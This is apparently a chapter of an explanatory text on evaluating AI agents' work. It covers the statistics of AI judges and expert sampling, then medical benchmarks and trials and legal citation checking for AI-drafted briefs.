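If an AI judge checks the agent, something has to check the judge, and then something has to check that checker. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe this as a form of the recursive monitoring problem in economics. The problem also affects research on AI judges. Litvak used an AI model to decide whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of its decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues relied mainly on a panel of three models, and compared the panel's decisions with a person's for only one paper.

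Checking the checkers is manageable because each layer of checking can be much smaller than the one below it. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 memos and experts check a random 200 of them in full. At $300 each, the expert checks cost $60,000, or $6 for each memo in the batch. A random sample of 200 would work almost as well for 100,000 memos, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the sample size and very little on the batch size. A few planted errors can then test whether the experts catch mistakes.

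Rerunnable scripts and Lean proofs need no further judge, so using them where the work allows also leaves less for the experts to check.

### Correcting the flag rate

The share of items that a judge flags is not the share that are unsound, because the judge misses some errors and raises some false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

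true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of memos. In validation, it caught 80% of unsound memos and passed 95% of sound ones, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. The estimated share of unsound memos is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%.

In a batch of 1,000 memos, about 93 are then unsound. The judge flags 75 of them and misses the other 18 or 19. It also flags 45 of the 907 sound memos, for a total of 120 flags. Only about 62% of the flags are right, although the judge passes 95% of sound work.

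The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 8% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 0% |

If five of the 100 sound memos in a validation set are wrongly flagged, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11.3%, and the true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. With 1,000 sound memos and 50 false alarms, the range for the true error rate narrows to roughly 7.5% to 11%. The catch rate matters less here, since lowering it from 80% to 70% would raise the estimated error rate only from 9.3% to 10.8%. When errors are fairly rare, the evaluator should therefore use most of the validation labels on sound work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labels between sound and flawed work.

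The correction can also mislead when the agent changes. Suppose the investor's current agent gets 10% of memos wrong and the judge catches 80% of those errors. A new agent gets 12% wrong, and its errors are more plausible, so the judge catches only half of them. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

| | Current agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 12% |
| Judge's flag rate | 12.5% | 10.4% |
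| Corrected with the old catch rate | 10% | 7.2% |
| Corrected with each agent's own catch rate | 10% | 12% |

An investor who reuses the old catch rate would switch to the worse agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, and both judges told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. In one comparison, reusing the calibration made the better model look worse, by a margin that seemed reliable.

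*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of AI training, likewise concludes that a checker's errors shift as the model it checks improves. The evaluator should therefore repeat the validation when the judge's model changes and also when the agent's model changes, in that case using the new agent's work.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose experts read 299 randomly chosen memos and find no errors. If 1% of all the memos had errors, the chance of drawing 299 without any would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A clean sample of this size therefore supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. As a shortcut, 3 divided by the number of items in a clean sample is roughly the highest error rate still plausible at that confidence level.

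| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Cost at $300 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $8,700 |
| 5% | 59 | $17,700 |
| 1% | 299 | $89,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $898,500 |

A clean sample doesn't prove that the rest of the batch has no errors. An error rate just under 1% still means nearly 100 unsound memos in a batch of 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they catch only 60%, they need to review 498 memos and find no errors to support the same claim.

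The evaluator should fix the sample size before looking at the results, because sampling until the numbers look good makes the stated confidence level wrong. If one of the 299 memos turns out to be unsound, the highest plausible rate of unsound memos rises to about 1.6%. To support a rate below 1% with one unsound memo, the evaluator must plan a sample of 473 from the start.

Related items also give less information than independent ones. If the 299 memos come in groups of about ten, each group on one company, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for judges gives 299 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107 independent memos. The sample then supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 2.8%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, shows how much grouping can matter. One of its systems made no wrong claims in 178, but the study's result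 on planted defects disappeared after a correction for grouping.

### A sampling plan

An evaluator can combine the judge, the experts and random sampling in one plan:

1. Before the agent starts, decide which items would do serious harm if they were wrong. Experts check all of these, whatever the judge finds.
2. Run the judge on everything else and have experts check every flagged item.
3. Have experts check a random sample of the items that the judge passed. The errors it missed can only be there.
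4. Set a number of errors that will trigger a higher sampling rate. If the sample reaches it, sample more, find the cause and recheck similar items.
5. Lower the rate again only after a run of clean samples, and return to heavy sampling when the agent or judge changes.

A program should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor its developers can prepare for the check.

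Suppose the investor gets 1,000 memos a month, and 50 of them concern purchases large enough to threaten the firm. The judge has the error rates from the earlier example, and the experts catch everything.

| Group | Memos | Expert checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence | 50 | 50 | $15,000 |
| Others that the judge flags | 114 | 114 | $34,200 |
| Others that the judge passes, 10% sample | 836 | 84 | $25,200 |
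| Total | 1,000 | 248 | $74,400 |

Checking every memo would cost $300,000. The plan leaves 752 memos unchecked, which saves $225,600 but lets through about 16 unsound memos. At $2,000 each, those cost the investor about $32,000, far less than the plan saves.

About 2% of the memos that the judge passes are unsound, so the sample of 84 should contain about two errors in a normal month. The investor could raise the sampling rate whenever a month's sample contains five or more. At the 2% error rate, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If a change to the agent pushed the error rate among passed memos to 10%, the rule would detect the increase within a month about 93% of the time. A single error of a new and serious kind should also trigger a higher sampling rate.

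### When sampling is unacceptable

In this example, if an unsound memo costs more than about $14,000, checking the remaining 752 memos would cost less than the errors among them, so sampling is no longer worthwhile. A higher catch rate would raise that threshold, and cheaper expert checks would lower it.

A low average error rate is not enough when a single error could cause a very large loss. One wrong payment might bankrupt a firm even if thousands of others were correct. The average is also a poor guide when nobody can reverse the action, such as sending confidential records to a stranger, or when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. A random sample will probably miss a rare error, and a check made after the action may find the error too late to help.

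Very low error rates are also impractical to demonstrate this way. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, experts would have to check almost three million items and find no errors, which would cost about $900 million at $300 per check.

Actions like these each need a check before they take effect. A program can enforce fixed limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients, and a person can review whatever requires judgement. A single reviewer may also miss errors, so the evaluator should plant some and measure what share the program and reviewer catch together. If they miss too many, the agent should be allowed to prepare the action but not to carry it out.

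## Judging medical work

A doctor can make the right diagnosis and still harm the patient by ordering a risky, unnecessary test, overlooking a second illness, or forgetting to explain which symptoms should bring the patient back. An evaluator who scores an agent only on its diagnosis will miss these errors.

### From first complaint to decision

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases, starting from a brief summary and having to ask for everything else. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells one case from the published study. A patient had been falling over for several months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and settled on a mixture of causes that missed the real one. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and the fact that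 they rarely ate fruit. It suspected scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, and confirmed it with a blood test.

The table follows the case through to treatment, although the simulation stops at the diagnosis. The entries on dangers and treatment come from ordinary medical practice.

| Step | In this case | What the evaluator should record |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | Falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums | Which causes the agent considers, and which of them are urgent |
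| Questions | Past operations and diet | Whether the agent asked about both, and what it did with the answers |
| Tests | Nerve tests or a vitamin C level | Which diagnoses each result could tell apart, and the test's cost and risk |
| Dangers | Leukaemia can also cause bruising and bleeding gums | Whether the agent ruled it out, and whether it asked about head injuries from the falls |
| Diagnosis | Scurvy | Whether it explains all the main symptoms |
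| Treatment and advice | Vitamin C | Whether the agent also checked for other deficiencies, and said when to seek urgent help |

An agent that guessed scurvy from the summary would get the same diagnostic score as one that first ruled out leukaemia. A gastric bypass can also leave a patient short of vitamin B12 or copper, and either shortage can weaken the legs, so a patient who received only vitamin C might keep falling.

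The evaluator should also note when the agent reached its diagnosis, since a correct answer may come too late to help. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study of real emergency patients in Boston, in which researchers graded an OpenAI model at three points between triage and hospital admission. The model did as well as the doctors, and often better.

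### Right answers from misread images

An agent can also reach the right diagnosis after misreading the evidence. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Vision, an early image-reading model, on multiple-choice picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But its explanation was flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right, usually because it had misunderstood the image. Its answer and explanation were both sound on only about 53% of the questions.

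That model is long obsolete, and a flawed explanation doesn't prove that the answer was a guess. Removing the image is a more direct test. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which models scored well on medical image questions without seeing the images, and sometimes confidently described images they had not been given. If a model scores 80% with the images and 65% without them, most of its score doesn't measure its ability to read scans.

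### Rubrics written by physicians

Most medical questions have no single right answer, so OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores responses against rubrics written by physicians. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the patient to more urgent care when necessary, and carries positive or negative points. A person or an AI judge marks whether the response meets each criterion.

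As with compliance scores for agents, a total score can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of five smaller things, such as clearly explaining possible causes. A response that does all five smaller things but never mentions an ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. One that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 40%, although it is much safer. The rubric needs to fail any response that omits the ambulance, or to score harm separately.

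### Harm and omission

The NOHARM benchmark focuses on harm. Wu and colleagues started with real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered details to protect the patients, and chose 100 cases in ten specialties. They listed dozens of possible actions for each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Counts as an error if the agent |
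|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Leaves it out (*omission*) |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm recorded either way |
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Recommends it (*commission*) |

Three physicians rate each action, and the further a rating is from 5, the worse the potential harm. A missed action counts as a severe error only if all three gave it a 9. For a simple urinary infection, an agent should order a urine test, choose a standard antibiotic and tell the patient when to come back. Prescribing opioids would be an error of commission.

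In tests that ran into June 2026, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Tools that search medical literature before answering had the lowest rates. Omissions, which a busy doctor can easily overlook, made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system they scored, so a patient who can't see a specialist may be better off with imperfect advice than with none.

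To combine the two kinds of error, Wu and colleagues use an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that it recommends. The study gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences. An agent that recommends nothing wrong but omits half of what the patient needs would get a perfect score on a check that looked only for bad advice. Its unweighted precision would also be 100%, but its recall would be 50% and its F1 67%.

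Some of the omissions may be less serious than they sound. The AI grader often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. Still, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80, against 0.78). The list of actions started from the suggestions of eight AI models, so the benchmark may not penalise an agent for missing a step that all eight overlooked.

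*IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in six models. All of them scored worse for omission than for commission, although the difference for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis. Claude Opus did the scoring and also received the best omission score, so bias in its own favour could have affected the ranking.

Rewarding completeness can also make care more expensive. Xi (2026) found that, across 200 cases, AI models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices (*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). NOHARM wouldn't detect this, because Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider harm to the patient and ignore money. An agent could order many tests of uncertain value without raising its harm rate, so evaluators should report cost as well as harm.

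### Medical citations

Many clinical tools cite sources so that doctors can check their advice, but NOHARM did not score citations. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a method for scoring them. An AI model writes a question from a medical text, and the model under test answers in two or three sentences with a web source for every fact. Another prompt then splits the answer into separate medical facts so that a checker can compare each one with its source.

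Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because a source may support only half of it. For example, a page may confirm that a drug treats an infection but not that it is safe in pregnancy. Medical work also raises the question of whether the evidence applies to the patient, which a citation check can't settle. A trial in healthy 40-year-olds may fully support the sentence that cites it and still be a poor guide to treating an 85-year-old with kidney disease.

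### Microsoft's simulated patients

The scurvy case comes from SDBench, Microsoft's test of *sequential diagnosis*, in which a doctor or an AI system decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft published the results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main scores.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
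|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Using references raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by 14 points, so banning them would have exaggerated the system's lead. But the physicians were still generalists working alone. In a hospital, specialists or a team would normally handle cases this hard, and Microsoft did not test either. Сизов (2026) writes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with MAI-DxO's method adding to it.

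That method has one model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. A third, the judge, scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, usually because it had been too strict.

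People often asked for tests that were not in the file. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the test was unlikely to help with the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that gave away the diagnosis.

The simulation also estimates the cost of the investigation, using $300 per visit and a US health system's price list for the tests. These figures come from the 2025 version, in which physicians had no references. The last column divides cost by accuracy.

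| | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 | $14,815 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 | $9,987 |
| MAI-DxO, limiting costs | 79.9% | $2,397 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,402 |

MAI-DxO's more accurate setting raises accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% but adds $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to diagnose a fatal but treatable disease, but not a mild one. In the 2026 results, a version designed to limit costs reached 81% on the hard cases for less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. This suggests that the high bills Xi describes depend partly on how developers set up a model.

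These are estimates of what tests would cost, and they leave out the harm and expense of treating the wrong disease. The simulation also leaves out frightened or forgetful patients and the skill of examining them. Real tests sometimes return misleading results, but the gatekeeper is unlikely to, because it keeps the results it invents consistent with the case. Every journal case was a serious puzzle, so the hard set can't show how often MAI-DxO would investigate a healthy person for a rare disease. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

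### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Two studies have followed real patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of classroom training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for advice the officer may ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to read it before continuing.

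*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

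A randomised trial followed in 2025, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Measure | With the tool | Without it |
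|---|---|---|
| Notes with an appropriate diagnosis | Odds 1.74 times as high | |
| Notes with an appropriate treatment plan | Odds 1.71 times as high | |
| Correct antibiotic decisions for patients with fever | 42% | 46% (no clear difference) |
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% (no clear difference) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients (no clear difference) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because patients from each clinic were not evenly split between the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and only 24 to the other. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped modestly or not at all. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the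 tool.

### When better process helps patients

Donabedian warned that a process score is only as useful as the link between the process and the patient's health. The Kenyan studies show several ways that link can be weak.

Most of the patients would have recovered anyway. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all failures, and a tool prevents 13% of the errors. Failures would then drop by 6.5%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.7. A trial would need about 350,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, even if all the clinicians were equally good. The trial's result is therefore compatible with a real but small benefit.

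The notes may also have improved more than the care, since AI Consult prompts officers about gaps in their notes and the experts rated the notes. The trial found no clear improvement in what officers did about fever, high blood pressure or malnutrition in children. Some of these groups of patients were small, so the tool may still have helped. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

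The tool looked even better when AI graded the notes. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assess the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, whereas physicians had found 13% fewer. An AI judge may give more credit to notes that another AI model helped write.

Good process should predict outcomes better when a missed step leads directly to harm and the illness won't clear up by itself. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer at Penda who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but recognising the defect affected the patient's health much more clearly than writing a more complete note about a cold would.

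NOHARM's cases are closer to the infant's than to a typical Penda visit, since doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of them. A high score there is more likely to matter to patients, though nobody has tested this. The physicians rated what could happen, and no patient received the advice. An evaluator could test the link between scores and patient care by counting the tests, prescriptions and referrals that patients received, concentrating on conditions where missing one is dangerous.

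### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the regulation of medical software depends partly on whether doctors can check its recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes one condition of the exemption, which is that the software must be intended to let a health professional review the basis for its recommendations without relying primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA can regulate software as a device if it fails this condition.

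The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, it recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended patients and the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. According to National Law Review, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician has to decide. If a decision is too urgent, the FDA may conclude that independent review isn't possible. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", and that the guidance doesn't address tools that patients use themselves.

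The FDA has also relaxed its requirement that software offer a list of recommendations. Software can now give a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This avoids padding the list with poor options, but the clinician then has no alternatives to compare.

The condition concerns what the software is intended to allow, so a developer could meet it even if doctors rarely check anything. Doctors often have little time to check; the median visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. If a tool makes six recommendations and a clinician needs two minutes to read the source for each, checking them all takes 12 minutes, longer than the median visit. The clinician can still check one or two of the most serious recommendations, provided the tool marks which ones those are and shows the exact source passage for each.

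Clinicians also seem to ignore good advice at least as readily as they accept bad advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

Wu and colleagues found something similar among 101 American physicians who wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but worse than leading models working alone. Physicians who used the chatbot averaged only 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot's, because the physicians and the model tended to miss different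 things.

But radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions, so telling clinicians to trust the software more would be risky. Before adopting a tool, a hospital can measure both problems by running simulated visits of normal length in which some of the tool's recommendations are deliberately wrong. It can then report how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject and how many right ones they adopt. If clinicians catch the errors when they have half an hour but miss them in 11 minutes, the tool isn't ready for a clinic with 11-minute visits, even if its labelling satisfies the FDA.

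## Judging legal work

A lawyer usually has more time to check a tool's work than a clinician, who may have time to check only one or two recommendations before the patient leaves. But the lawyer has to answer to the court for everything in a filing. The hardest document to check is the *brief*, a written argument that relies on *authorities*, mostly earlier court decisions.

### Five checks on a brief

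A checker can ask five questions about an AI-drafted brief, in this order:

1. Does each authority exist?
2. Is each quotation exact?
3. Does the authority support the brief's statement?
4. Is it still good law, or has a later decision or statute overturned it?
5. Does the brief leave out authority that goes against it?

Here is an invented paragraph from a tenant's brief, with invented cases:

> The landlord returned the deposit after 60 days, so she owes the tenant twice the amount. A landlord who misses the 30-day deadline must pay double (*Adams v. Reed*). The deadline is "strict and allows no excuse" (*Baker v. Holt*). It applies even if the tenant leaves no forwarding address (*Clark v. Moss*). The tenant does not have to prove bad faith (*Dunn v. Price*).

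| Check | What the checker does | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up all four cases | Three exist, but the reference for *Adams* leads to an unrelated tax case |
| Quotation | Searches *Baker* for the quoted words | The court wrote "strict and allows few excuses" |
| Support | Reads *Clark* | The court held that the deadline starts only when the tenant gives an address; the brief repeats the tenant's losing argument |
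| Good law | Looks up later decisions about *Dunn* | The state's highest court overruled it in 2024 |
| Omission | Researches the law on deposits from scratch | A binding decision allows double payment only if the landlord still hasn't paid when the tenant sues |

The last finding defeats the tenant's claim even if the lawyer fixes everything else, and nothing in the paragraph points to it.

### Checks that software can do

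The first two checks take little effort because one is a lookup and the other is a text search. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI agents do them. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half, and added 300 AI-written summaries of what courts had decided.

Nearly all the agents found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched case names. GPT-5 also found 95% of the altered quotations, although the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. It found 83% of the misstated rulings but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because many page numbers appear only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

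False alarms were a bigger problem, since only 41% of GPT-5's flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, was right in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. Newer models have since replaced both. A smaller share of flags would be right on a careful lawyer's brief, because it contains fewer real errors.

Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Of 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false, while GPT-5 often searched elsewhere and flagged 25%. When a lookup fails, the checker should therefore search a second database before anyone accuses the drafter of inventing a case.

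### Checks that need a lawyer

Somebody has to read a court decision to check whether it supports what a filing says about it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a court filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The corrected filing would pass a quotation check because it no longer contained the quotations. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

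For the fourth check, lawyers use a *citator*, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overruled or criticised a case. The check is quick with a subscription, but Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener doesn't provide a citator. This makes the check hard for people who represent themselves in court.

A citator cannot settle the fifth. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that finding an omission requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. Williams, who works for New York's courts, cites a New York judge who considers AI-generated filings that ignore binding appellate decisions a major problem.

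Opposing lawyers provide some protection, since they have a strong incentive to look for the missing case. But the client may have already paid for a hopeless argument by the time they find it, and an opponent without a lawyer may never find it.

### Right answers with the wrong source

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of commercial legal research tools, calls an answer *correct* if it is accurate and relevant, and *grounded* if it cites legal sources that support its main claims. A final-answer score combines the two. The paper illustrates the distinction by asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

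| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded |
| Yes, with no source | Correct | Ungrounded |
| No | Incorrect | Not assessed |

Answer-only evaluation would pass the first three. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so the *Miranda* answer fails. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations rests on a looser definition, which a tool could satisfy by linking to a real but irrelevant case.

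The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, put together 202 questions, 40 of them from existing question sets. They registered the questions before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. The questions covered general research, differences between courts, recent changes in the law, simple facts about cases, and false premises. Three people graded the answers by hand, and a fourth independently graded 48 of them, agreeing with the original grade on 85% (a kappa of 0.77).

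| Tool | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete (refused or ungrounded) | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. It hallucinated in almost half of its complete answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

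Many of the errors would have passed a check that the cited cases exist. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law using a standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The case it cited for the standard was still good law and had a positive mark from the citator, so a checker also had to look up the older case that the standard came from. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which left the checker nothing to look up.

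The researchers tested these products between March and May 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current versions. Lawyers still quote them, for example in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), partly because there are few newer measurements. Williams's review from July 2026 describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to other professors' answers about contract law. The professors judged which answer would be better for students, so their preferences don't show how often the answers were wrong.

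Liu and colleagues measured error rates for newer models, but in ordinary chatbots. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were to non-existent or misnamed cases. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

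### What courts have caught

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record.

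Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects such decisions from around the world. It covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few where AI use was only alleged. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them American, according to the software company Vaquill.

Two decisions from 2026 show what a check for fake cases can miss. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The federal court in Mississippi ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. Williams criticizes the policy for not specifying how much checking this tool and task required.

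New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The first three checks should therefore cover witness statements and exhibits as well as legal authorities.

A database of caught errors doesn't show how often AI gets the law wrong, because nobody has good figures for how many AI-assisted filings people make or what share of the bad ones courts catch. Suppose courts catch 2,000 bad filings in a year. If people made 2 million AI-assisted filings and courts caught half of the bad ones, 0.2% of the filings were bad. If people made only 200,000 and courts caught one bad filing in twenty, 20% were bad.

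The total also rises when more people use AI or more judges look for mistakes. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, so use has probably grown a lot. Courts also catch fake cases more easily than omissions, so the mix of errors in the database is unlikely to match the mix in filings.

### The verification-value paradox

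Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that efficiency gains from AI in legal practice create a correspondingly greater need for manual checking, so the net benefit is often negligible. The argument rests partly on lawyers' duties of honesty to the court, which they can't hand over to a tool. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

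Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a legal practitioner, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes and barely discusses work outside court. It also points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' work, and that many reuse citations without reading the cases. A fair comparison should therefore include the work of properly checking a human draft. In Yuvaraj's defence, a reader reasonably comments under the article that a lawyer can waste a long time searching for a case that doesn't exist.

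The answer depends on the task, as two invented examples show. In one, an agent drafts a brief with 30 authorities. In the other, an agent searches 500 contracts for clauses that let a customer leave if the company changes hands, finds them in 100, and gives the page for each.

| | Brief | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work by hand | 20 hours | 83 hours |
| Instructing the agent and revising | 4 hours | 1 hour |
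| Checking what it produced | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Looking for what it missed | 5 hours | 17 hours |
| Time saved | 3 hours (15%) | 62 hours (75%) |

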